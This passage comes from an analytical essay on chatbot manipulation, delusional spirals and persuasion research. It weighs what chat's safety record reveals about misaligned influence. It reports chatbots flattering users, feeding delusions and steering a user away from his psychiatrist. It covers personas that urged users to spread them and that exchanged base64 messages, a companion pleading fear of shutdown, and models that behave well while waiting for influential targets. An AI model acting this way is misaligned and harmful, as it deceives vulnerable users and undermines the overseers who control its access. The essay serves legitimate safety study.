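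After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic and identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and described the hidden aim it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the tactics used so far.

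Before and after the chat, participants rated how true a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Those with DISARM also thought much worse of the chatbot, and their rating of how ethical it was fell by more than four fifths of a standard deviation. Their intention to act on its advice fell by less, about half a standard deviation.

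Most people did not confront the chatbot even when they could see the tags. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% questioned the chatbot's motives. People more often argued with what it said or asked for other options. Those who resisted less tended to be influenced more, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The main weakness is that the tags came from the chatbot's own plans. Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and a hidden aim, and DISARM displayed them. Outside an experiment, the operator of a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to share these plans, so somebody would have to detect the tactics from the text. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's agreement with them was barely above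 chance (0.01 to 0.11).

The experiment shows that people can resist manipulation when something points it out correctly, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. The experiment included no honest chatbot, so we can't tell whether DISARM improved people's judgement or made them suspicious of everything. A reader might reject good medical advice if a tag appeared under it by mistake. DISARM revealed the chatbot's hidden aims as well as its tactics, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing those aims, which also helped people in the campaign experiment.

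Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have sensibly left the conversation earlier.

### What ends a delusional spiral

People who have been through a delusional spiral should be able to say what got them out. In the Stanford-led study *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of them, recruited from an online community for such people. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories, and the chatbot sometimes became an "intellectual authority". Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to get patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

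The published findings do not establish what ended these spirals. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, has a heading for "the break" but gives only short remarks such as "I was just wrong", without describing what led up to them. It gives more detail on what didn't help. Participants had rejected concerns from people around them, including family, and one had tried to get the same chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

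An outside check helps most when the person checking doesn't rely on the same information or make the same mistakes as the reader. Suppose the man who believes in a plot and his sister each have a 50% chance of failing to see that it isn't real. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If she hears only his version and believes it whenever he does, the chance is 50%, the same as if he hadn't asked her.

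His sister can do better, because she can notice that he has stopped sleeping and talk to one of the colleagues. A clinician has more training and is less personally involved, but usually depends on what the patient says. The Pulitzer Center carries an account of a British man, Jim, who suspected that a chatbot was making him ill but couldn't make his family or doctors understand. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to take him to jail. By the end of the day he was in a psychiatric facility. His doctors now believe that his chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make the connection.

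Jim had noticed the problem, but his outside checks failed because they tested for something else. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who published the case of the woman trying to reach her brother, recommends that patients tell their doctors what they discuss with AI. He and a colleague told López González that health care providers should ask about it. If providers ask routinely, the subject can come up even when the patient doesn't think the chatbot is a problem.

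A second AI model could also check a conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tested this on 30 conversations. Claude read each one message by message, looking for a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment), and judged each message five times. When all five judgements had to agree, Claude flagged all ten conversations that contained such a relationship and none of the other 20. When a majority was enough, it also flagged six of the ten conversations in which the chatbot was only sycophantic.

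However, Claude had also written all 30 conversations, so the test may show only that it recognises its own idea of an unhealthy attachment. A more independent check would use a different model on real conversations and compare its judgements with those of humans. A second chatbot that the user consults himself is a weaker safeguard, because he decides what to tell it. Starting a new chat removes the history, but he still brings his own account of what his colleagues are up to.

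### How a long conversation changes the model

The man's chatbot has a similar problem, since it bases its replies on their whole conversation so far. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. A researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

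The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's side itself. They added a new message from Lee, for example about stopping his medication or cutting off his family. They compared the models' replies when given no history, the first 50 turns and all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

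| Model | Average risk | Average safety | What a longer history did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
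| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and stayed about there |

With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. With the full history, it told him it was "an emergent mind", and when he wondered whether he was unwell, it assured him that the glitches were real. Gemini often recognised the danger but argued as if the delusion were true. For instance, it urged Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers so that he could keep cataloguing glitches, which would have left him without that reason to take them if he had stopped believing in the glitches.

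Gemini also steered Lee away from people who might have checked his beliefs. It advised him not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his "awakening", and it refused to help him write a letter explaining the simulation to his family, because they might think he was having a breakdown and try to medicate him. GPT-5.2 also refused to write that letter, but offered one in which Lee told his family that he was frightened and needed help.

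Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the long history as evidence that something was wrong. Claude typically stopped, admitted that its earlier replies had made things worse and urged Lee to contact someone he trusted. But in one reply, it told him that the awakening was real while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers.

Most of the scores rest on a single reply to each message, and Lee was not a real patient, so nobody knows whether the better replies would have changed his mind. The models are also out of date, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026 and all the companies involved have released newer models. But the age of the results doesn't weaken their most encouraging finding, which is that GPT-5 Instant helped build Lee's delusion in September 2025 while GPT-5.2 Instant, released that December, resisted it. OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, also showed large improvements.

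Chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of delusional spirals as of August 2026. *DelusionEval* (2026) found this using 677 test conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. People also find these replies hard to judge. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, one research assistant first thought GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, because of its "fancy language", but then reread the replies and found the same content over and over.

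### Simulated users in distress

Lee's messages combined delusion with distress, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated them. The researchers created 30 fictional people from 40 real cases and wrote two versions of each, one with a delusion and one without. A language model played each version in 16-turn conversations that grew more distressed and ended with talk of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

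Every model confirmed delusional ideas in fewer than 6% of replies when the conversation contained no delusion. When it did contain one, the rate stayed below 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 but reached 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help in 37.2% of replies to people who were only distressed and 8.3% of replies to people who were also deluded.

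These models detected the distress. When the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion. Asking for that assessment made their replies safer in ordinary conversations, but not when the person was deluded. Confirmation of delusions fell when the researchers instead asked the model to check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to respond.

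That fix depends on the model recognising a delusion, which some models could not do reliably. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from people who had no delusion. DISARM had the same problem, because a warning's usefulness depends on correctly detecting when it is needed.

The experiment used simulated users and another language model as the main judge, though human raters mostly agreed with the judge on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Anyone can download and run the four weaker models, so people can keep using them after better successors are released. A developer's safety improvements to its own chatbot may not protect someone who uses an older model elsewhere.

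### How these harms came to light

Aquilina and colleagues took their 40 cases from news reports, court documents and people's own accounts. Most of the known cases became public through these sources, and each source misses some people.

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project after being alarmed by a case he had witnessed. He searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to fill in a form. He told WAER that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten replies, which described six deaths or hospital admissions. Families are far more likely to post about a catastrophe, so these figures don't show how common such outcomes are among chatbot users, or even among people in spirals. The group later introduced researchers and journalists to people who wanted to talk, and it had received 350 cases by the time the Stanford chat-log study appeared, according to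 Futurism.

People who had recovered also compared experiences. A woman named Small, who had used ChatGPT to write screenplays, told CBS News that many of those she met had begun to spiral in April 2025, when ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Her explanation fits the finding that a long history can make some models worse. But OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in the same month, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two possible causes. Each person had seen only their own conversations, so they noticed the pattern only by comparing notes.

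Clinicians found cases when patients arrived in hospital, and courts heard cases when families sued. Chandra and colleagues count five wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Hospitals and courts are more likely to see cases that ended in an emergency, and will probably not see someone who quietly loses his friends over two years.

A complaint requires a person to notice the harm, connect it with the chatbot and bother to report it. As a hypothetical example, suppose chatbots give 1,000 people bad travel advice, half of them notice and a fifth of those complain. The company receives 100 complaints. If chatbots instead lead 1,000 people to believe in plots that don't exist, and only 2% realise it, the company receives four complaints at the same rate of complaining. This difference arises even if nobody hides anything, because people who still believe in the plots think the chatbot has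 shown them the truth and see no reason to complain.

Most people who speak publicly about a spiral have come out of one or are speaking for someone who died or fell ill. People still in a spiral are largely missing from the record, as are people who are content with their attachment to a chatbot. This limits safety tests, because researchers can build test cases only from the kinds of harm they have heard about.

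### Protections that don't need the reader to notice

Labels, published instructions and DISARM help only if the affected person uses the information. The same is true of a relative's concern, unless the relative can get help without the person's agreement. Changes to the model's replies don't depend on the person in this way. Lee did not have to doubt his beliefs or read a warning before GPT-5.2 questioned them.

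Testing before release doesn't depend on the reader either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readily a model feeds delusional spirals. These tests have to include long conversations to be useful. With no conversation history, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than they were after 116 turns, and GPT-5.2 looked less careful.

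The Stanford researchers also suggest filters that flag dangerous conversations and clear rules for what happens when someone seems likely to harm themselves or others. Sarma and his colleagues plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records to look for signs of a crisis. He hopes companies could then restrict a user's access or, for a child, alert the parents. The Stanford group acknowledges that privacy could be an obstacle, since such filters have to examine private conversations.

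False alarms are another problem, because serious cases are rare. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, 700 in every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so only about 6% of those flagged would have shown these signs. That would be a poor basis for calling someone's family, but it could be good enough for making the chatbot's next reply more careful, where a mistake does a healthy user very little harm.

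Clinicians who routinely ask about chatbot use depend less on the patient's insight than those who wait for the patient to bring it up, though the patient still has to answer honestly. Better chatbot replies and pre-release tests are the protections that depend least on the patient. They depend instead on the company, which may face pressure from users who liked the old model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o, so people outside the company also need to be able to run the tests.

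## Whether human reading was weakest where misaligned influence would act

In August 2025, users who were attached to GPT-4o got OpenAI to bring it back, though nothing suggests that the model had steered them towards that. A misaligned system could produce similar pressure to serve an aim of its own. Chatbots have a fairly good safety record for products with so many users, but the following argument gives a reason to doubt that this record shows such influence is unlikely or that people would resist it.

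1. People who read chatbots' replies stopped some harms by rejecting bad output.
2. They stopped a smaller share of harms when the text acted on their own beliefs, feelings or attachments.
3. A misaligned system that could only produce text would have to work through people's beliefs and feelings.
4. The failures seen so far, such as delusional spirals and emotional dependence, tell us something about how such a system would influence people.
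5. So chat's safety record is weak evidence about misaligned influence.

Chat may have been safe partly because people could reject bad output. If that protection fails when the output acts on the reader, a system that worked by influencing people would meet less resistance than chat's safety record suggests.

### Whether readers stopped fewer harms to themselves

Readers did stop some harms. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, students still rejected about half of the faulty programs after the model's training had made the faults harder to find. Real users presumably reject some bad answers too, and the argument doesn't depend on how many.

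It is harder to show that readers caught a smaller share of harms to themselves than of other errors, because no study has measured both rates in the same way. Readers also miss many ordinary errors. In the puzzle experiment, which didn't involve anyone's feelings or relationships, they caught only about 20%, so the rate for harms to themselves could not be much lower.

A fair test would give the same people two kinds of bad reply, equally plausible and well written. One kind might get a train fare wrong, and the other might wrongly assure a man that his brother has no reason to be angry with him. Researchers would count how many of each kind people rejected. They would have trouble establishing whether the brother had reason to be angry, and they could not ethically push anyone into a serious false belief.

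A better reason to accept the premise is that errors in a piece of work often face further checks. Suppose readers catch half of the errors in chatbot replies, whether the reply concerns their work or their own lives. If a programmer misses a flaw, a colleague and a scanning program may still catch it. If each independently catches half, one flaw in eight gets through all three checks (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The man may tell nobody else what he believes about his brother, and without further checks half of such errors get through. On these invented numbers, an error about the reader's own life is four times as likely to get through, although readers spot both kinds equally well.

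A chatbot can also undermine a check that the reader has already made. In one of the logs Moore and colleagues studied, a user discussing whether the AI was sentient brought it articles and accounts from other people that suggested it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A reader who is told the wrong drug dose can still find the right one in a drug reference, but this user now had a reason to distrust the people who disagreed.

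A persuasive chatbot sometimes makes few errors for a reader to catch. The one that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested raised support for a policy by more than 12 points, yet 95.7% of its claims passed their threshold for accuracy. A reader who spotted every inaccurate claim would still have been left with about 22 of every 23, all on one side. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, true but selected facts misled a perfect reasoner. They conclude that we should not blame delusional spirals on lazy thinking or a lack of vigilance.

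Human reading was plausibly weakest where misaligned influence would act, but mainly because harms to the reader go through fewer later checks and can occur without any false statement. There is little evidence that people are worse at noticing errors about themselves than other errors.

### What a system limited to text could do

People worried about persuasion by AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagined chatbots with millions of daily users. Companies would first tune them to keep people talking and could later retrain them to promote an ideology. He worried chiefly about what people would do with such tools. For example, members of a political or religious movement might use them on themselves to become more faithful believers.

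Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, and he did not think the tools were likely to drive the world insane. But he argued that even a modest decline in society's collective judgement would be dangerous if it came just as people needed to recognise and deal with AI's risks. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The discussion of his post also covered an AI that took over the world only by persuading people to obey it. Humans would still do all the fighting, research and accounting, so the takeover would look like one group of people conquering the others.

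In 2021, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described what strong persuasion by a chatbot would look like. In her more demanding version, people know that a chatbot may lie and fake evidence, but after talking to it, half of them still trust it more than their other sources for the next few days. In her milder version, half of users form a bond with a companion chatbot over some months, and it then affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

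Barnes thought the milder version was more likely to arrive early. She argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in brief encounters with strangers, but that friends and partners influence us a great deal because they spend so much time with us. A chatbot can spend that much time with millions of people, while a human persuader can do so with only a few. She also thought developers could train a system to persuade long before they could train one to carry out plans lasting months, because they can find out within minutes or days whether somebody has changed their mind.

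She judged the danger from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth of the danger from more standard alignment failures, though she stressed that the two overlap. In one of her pessimistic scenarios, companies fight off regulation through companion chatbots that tell users they are afraid of being shut down. The campaign for GPT-4o suggests that attached users may defend a model even if nobody scripts such an appeal.

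A misaligned system limited to text could do harm without influencing people's beliefs and feelings, for example by hiding a flaw in technical work. A programmer given deliberately weakened code would be a filter, because the damage would be to a server and its users. Readers have trouble catching hidden flaws too, since the students caught fewer faulty programs after the model that wrote them was rewarded merely for programs that looked right.

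The premise holds up better for people who ask a chatbot for advice instead of code. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay mainly about governments, argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy. Its example is telling an official that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The essay says an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but probably wouldn't need to. An official who stopped trusting a good adviser would be in much the same position as the man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him, but the official's mistake could affect a whole country.

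### From flattery to influence with a direction

The failures seen so far may be weak evidence about a misaligned system. A sycophantic chatbot reinforces its user's existing views, whereas a misaligned system would have to move people toward views they were not already inclined to hold. In the simulation of delusional spirals, the flattering but truthful bot made a user who was only 1% sure of a falsehood even less likely to believe it. A system that tried to implant a particular belief by flattery alone would succeed only with people who already half believed it.

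Most users also came to no known harm, and many of the worst cases involved vulnerable people. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Stevie Chancellor says AI does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. At Vanderbilt, doctors' notes suggested that a chatbot had started the illness in only three of 28 patients. If chatbots mostly worsen existing illness, we may learn little from these cases about what a chatbot could do to a healthy engineer or civil servant.

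The persuasion trials partly address both objections. In them, chatbots moved ordinary adults towards a conclusion that the researchers had chosen, often against the participants' initial views. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions. That matters because people who change their answers on a questionnaire do not always act differently.

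Not every study finds that ordinary people are persuadable. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 people through structured conversations with one of four leading models about topics such as climate change. The researchers found persuasion only among susceptible people, and they attribute it to trust in AI and emotional appeals. The British experiments had about 100 times as many participants, so they were much better able to detect modest effects in everyone else. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a model can persuade everyone it talks to.

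Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that persuasion is generally hard and that chatbots have no superhuman power to persuade. He says their new ability is to hold persuasive conversations with enormous numbers of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments found the largest effects, list several reasons why those effects might matter less outside a study. For example, messages tend to vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and platforms may require users to prove that they are human.

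These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will easily transform public opinion, but they are less relevant to a system that needed to influence only a few people, such as the engineers who decide what it may access. Even if only susceptible people were at risk, that would be little comfort if the system could find them. The simulated therapist chatbot described earlier learned to encourage harmful behaviour in just 2% of its users. However, those users were language models, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) warns that tests on AI stand-ins may overestimate how easily real people are persuaded.

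A more basic limitation of the trials is that people set the chatbots' goals. The trials show that models can persuade when told to, but not that models try to persuade anyone for ends of their own. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier experiments did not track how often models resorted to manipulation. Their own study did, but its model was also pursuing a goal set by the researchers.

In delusional spirals, long and flattering conversations weakened people's outside checks, but the chatbots weren't steering them toward a preset conclusion. Chatbots in the persuasion trials were, but those conversations were short and relied mainly on facts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that models tend to rely on analysis, while messages written by people are usually more emotionally vivid. The most worrying possibility, and the one closest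 to Barnes's milder version, is that a chatbot wins someone's trust over months and then uses it to promote a conclusion. None of the experiments described here tested that.

Some users might do little to resist a chatbot's influence. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found people who called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions about money, relationships and daily routine. Some of these conversations had more than 100 exchanges. One user told Claude, "you know better than me." A system steering these people towards an aim of its own would not have had to win an argument with them, though nothing suggests that Claude was doing so.

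The observed failures are therefore some evidence of how people's defences can weaken, and the trials show that models can push people in a chosen direction. This evidence shows little about how often a model would do so unprompted.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the delusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think the delusion cases reveal something about the models themselves. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they worry that chatbots fed people's delusions while seeming to know better, and kept doing so while developers tried to stop them. They accept that chatbots do a lot of good, and they are not arguing that small harms now will grow into large ones.

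ChatGPT could explain why it is wrong to tell someone close to psychosis that he is a genius uncovering cosmic secrets, yet still say this to such a person. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man, John, who agrees that flattering such people is harmful but does it to his own friends. They say nobody should give John enormous power, no matter how vulnerable his friends were or how helpful he is to everyone else. In their view, the gap between his words and actions shows that he isn't steering in a good direction.

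The comparison answers the objection about vulnerable people quite well, because John's behaviour is bad even if his friends would have fallen ill anyway. It is less convincing about why a chatbot behaves as it does. When John breaks his own rule, we assume that he remembers it and has some other motive. But a language model's replies depend heavily on the conversation so far, and GPT-4o gave far safer replies to the same messages without a history of delusional chat. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on the book's website, concedes that ChatGPT might in some sense forget what it knows six hours into a conversation. It also suggests that ChatGPT might be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, or a mixture of things too odd to guess.

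Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the models did not seem strategic. ChatGPT fed the delusions of a hedge fund manager, among others, but never tried to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it more. Yudkowsky and Soares describe local habits that push towards flattery and delusion, without a mature and consistent preference behind them. These habits fall well short of clear misaligned influence, but they think training could turn similar ones into something dangerous in a much more capable system.

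The essay *healthy ai relationships as a microcosm* interprets the same behaviour as a sign that training narrowly missed its aim. Training on human feedback worked, it argues, but people respond well to some things that aren't good for them, and strong optimisation amplifies that small difference. On this view, today's chatbots are much closer to sharing human values than to pursuing an alien goal. Both sides accept that what training rewards differs slightly from what people need. They disagree about whether the gap would stay small in more powerful systems, and cases of delusion among chatbot users can't settle that question.

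Developments since August 2025 give only limited help. By then OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of targeted tests, down from 14.5%, and GPT-5.2 later resisted a delusion that GPT-4o reinforced. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that such failures are preventable and that developers should now be expected to prevent them. This weakens the claim that developers cannot control the behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would probably suppress this symptom and that the underlying problem would then show up in other ways. Their view allows for both failure and success at fixing delusions, so the success hardly counts against it. New kinds of unintended behaviour would support their view, and a long period without any would count against it.

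### Personas that asked people to spread them

Some users have reported chatbots that seemed to want something for themselves. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbot had taken on a persona with its own name and style, which typically talked about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o.

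Many of these users went on to promote the persona. They posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also saved "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Some published long manifestos written by the persona and said they hoped developers would train future models on them.

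In one case, two personas talked to each other through their users and switched to base64, a code that software can easily decode but people can't read at a glance. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. The messages she decoded included a commitment to non-violence.

If a persona had an aim in the sense used here, its outputs would tend to bring about the same result across many situations. Some of Lopez's findings fit this. People with very different interests posted about the same themes, and some were upset to find that others had the same supposedly private insights. The persona often suggested moving to another model. Most of these users had not previously seemed likely to start such a project.

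Other details fit less well with the personas having an aim of spreading ideas about spirals. Lopez also found personas that opposed those ideas and seemed to be echoing users who opposed them, but such an aim should have survived a change of user. She searched for people who posted about their personas, so she would have missed anyone whose chatbot produced the same mystical talk but who closed the window and forgot about it. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues read, at least the user clearly had an aim. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, pasted the result into several conversations and kept revising it.

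A commenter on Lopez's essay argued that users' beliefs could explain most of the spread. Someone who thinks he has met a suffering, conscious being has an ordinary reason to save its files and speak up for it. The commenter compared her approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even when the person means well, and that the AI had often encouraged the user's sense of importance. Both could be right, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious helps create the belief its user acts on.

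The shared themes may also have appeared because they help beliefs spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on AI agents in *Mind Viruses*. They gave one agent in a group a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and told it to convert the others. They also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that spread best. Whatever belief they promoted, the successful versions were full of talk about consciousness, persistence, resonance and "nodes" in a network.

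Those themes were present before any selection for spreading. When the researchers asked the model for such instructions without testing which ones spread, 96% of its first attempts mentioned consciousness or persistence, as did 99% of the successful versions. Science-fiction talk of nodes appeared in 86% of the first attempts and 79% of the successful versions. Most other models they tried made similar associations. Thousands of users could therefore meet the same mystical character because their chatbots had learned similar associations, without any shared plan.

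However, the themes did help ideas spread. Instructions tended to work less well without them, especially instructions that promoted harmful beliefs. The researchers also found a pattern in two models' internal activity that corresponded to the themes. Strengthening this pattern made the models contact other agents more often, though it may also have contained some of the instruction to spread. So a model's style of talking and its tendency to promote itself may be linked even if the model has no aim.

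The spread of ideas among agents was also fairly easy to stop, since a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread ideas in this way but no evidence of great success. These results come from conversations between agents, so they don't show how well a warning would protect a lonely person who is fond of a persona.

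Text can become better at spreading even without an aim. If some versions of a persona lead users to post more, more people will copy those versions. Douglas therefore argues in *Persona Parasitology* that people are copying the pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could be sincere about wanting peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. Its apparent good intentions would then be weak evidence of its effects.

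Douglas also predicted that, if this kind of selection is strong, distinct strains of persona would appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. People can now check this, and it would count against his theory if the personas still all looked alike. Ideas failed to spread widely on Moltbook, which is weak evidence against the theory because Moltbook covers only one of the routes he describes.

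Lopez thinks the personas most likely spread without malice or planning, and the evidence favours that view. The personas are better evidence that people will act for a chatbot than that any chatbot had an aim. For months, some users posted text that a model had written, saved its files and tried to influence the training of its successors. A system that did have an aim could use people's willingness to do such things.

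### What low harm implies about the models

If readers protect themselves poorly, something else must explain why so few have come to serious harm. The obvious explanation is that the models seldom produce harmful output, which counts against the view that chat's safety record is uninformative.

Suppose that serious harm to the reader follows one chat in 10,000. The earlier formula, harm = *b* × (1 − *c*), lets us work backwards to the share of chats with bad output:

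*b* = harm ÷ (1 − *c*).

For a given rate of harm, if readers catch less of the bad output, the models must have produced less of it. Suppose bad output gets past readers in 0.01% of chats. If readers catch 99% of bad output, then 1% of chats must contain some (0.0001 ÷ 0.01). If they catch only 20%, the share is 0.0125%, or one chat in 8,000 (0.0001 ÷ 0.8), which is 80 times lower.

Sharma and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they examined conversations instead of waiting for complaints. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But they searched for recognisable problems such as confirmed delusions and invented facts, so a model that gave a slightly slanted answer whenever someone asked how much to trust AI might never have been flagged. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, the share with a moderate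 or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

Factors other than careful readers and well-behaved models could have limited the harm. Friends, jobs and a night's sleep may have brought people back to reality, and the effects of persuasion fade. Earlier models may also have been too weak to do much damage, but that would be no reassurance about newer models, which have tended to be more persuasive.

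The calculation also assumes that somebody records every harm. If only one harm in ten is recorded, the true rate is ten times the recorded rate, and the implied share of bad output also rises tenfold. The table shows what one recorded harm in 10,000 chats would imply in that case.

| Catch rate | Every harm recorded | One in 10 recorded | One in 100 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% of chats contain bad output | 10% | 100% |
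| 20% | 0.0125% | 0.125% | 1.25% |

Readers have to notice a problem both to catch bad output and to report harm. A reader who sees through 99% of bad replies will probably also realise when one has hurt them, while a reader who sees through 20% may never find out. The realistic comparison could therefore be between the top left and bottom right of the table, where the implied shares are 1% and 1.25%. On those figures, the model whose readers notice little behaved slightly worse, and the reassuring factor of 80 disappears. Nobody knows what share of these harms becomes known.

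A model might also behave well in ordinary chats and try to influence people only when it had more to gain, for instance when talking to someone who controls its permissions. It could do this without a conscious plan to wait. The simulated therapist's behaviour similarly depended on whom it was talking to. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger aims that usually coincide with helping would both be helpful in a typical conversation.

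The record is strong evidence against constant manipulation, but it doesn't help distinguish a model that is waiting from one that is well behaved. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model constantly manipulates people, a 10% chance that it is waiting and an 80% chance that it is well behaved. Suppose also that we would have only a 1% chance of seeing so little harm if the model were a constant manipulator, but would be certain to see so little if it were waiting or well behaved. After we see the record, the chance of a constant manipulator falls to about 0.1%, the chance that the model is waiting rises to about 11%, and the chance that it is well behaved rises to about 89%. The well-behaved model is still eight times as likely as the waiting one.

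A good record is not always a sign that a model is waiting for a chance to do harm. To stay hidden, a waiting model would have to recognise the right occasion reliably, often with no memory of its other conversations. Companies also retire models after a year or two, and a model that found no such occasion before then would have done no harm. These points may justify a starting estimate well below 10%, but they count for less as models gain memory, take on longer tasks and have more contact with people who make decisions about AI.

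Chat's safety record is therefore weak evidence only about some kinds of misaligned influence. It does suggest that widely used chatbots have not been manipulating most people in obvious ways, and the worse readers are at resisting manipulation, the more of the credit for that belongs to the models. The record is much weaker evidence about subtle influence, influence on rare targets, or influence in situations that ordinary users never create. Another billion chats about recipes and homework would add little, because a misaligned model waiting for one of those situations would behave as well in them as an aligned model. We would learn more from tests that imitate the rare situations, provided the model couldn't tell it was being tested.
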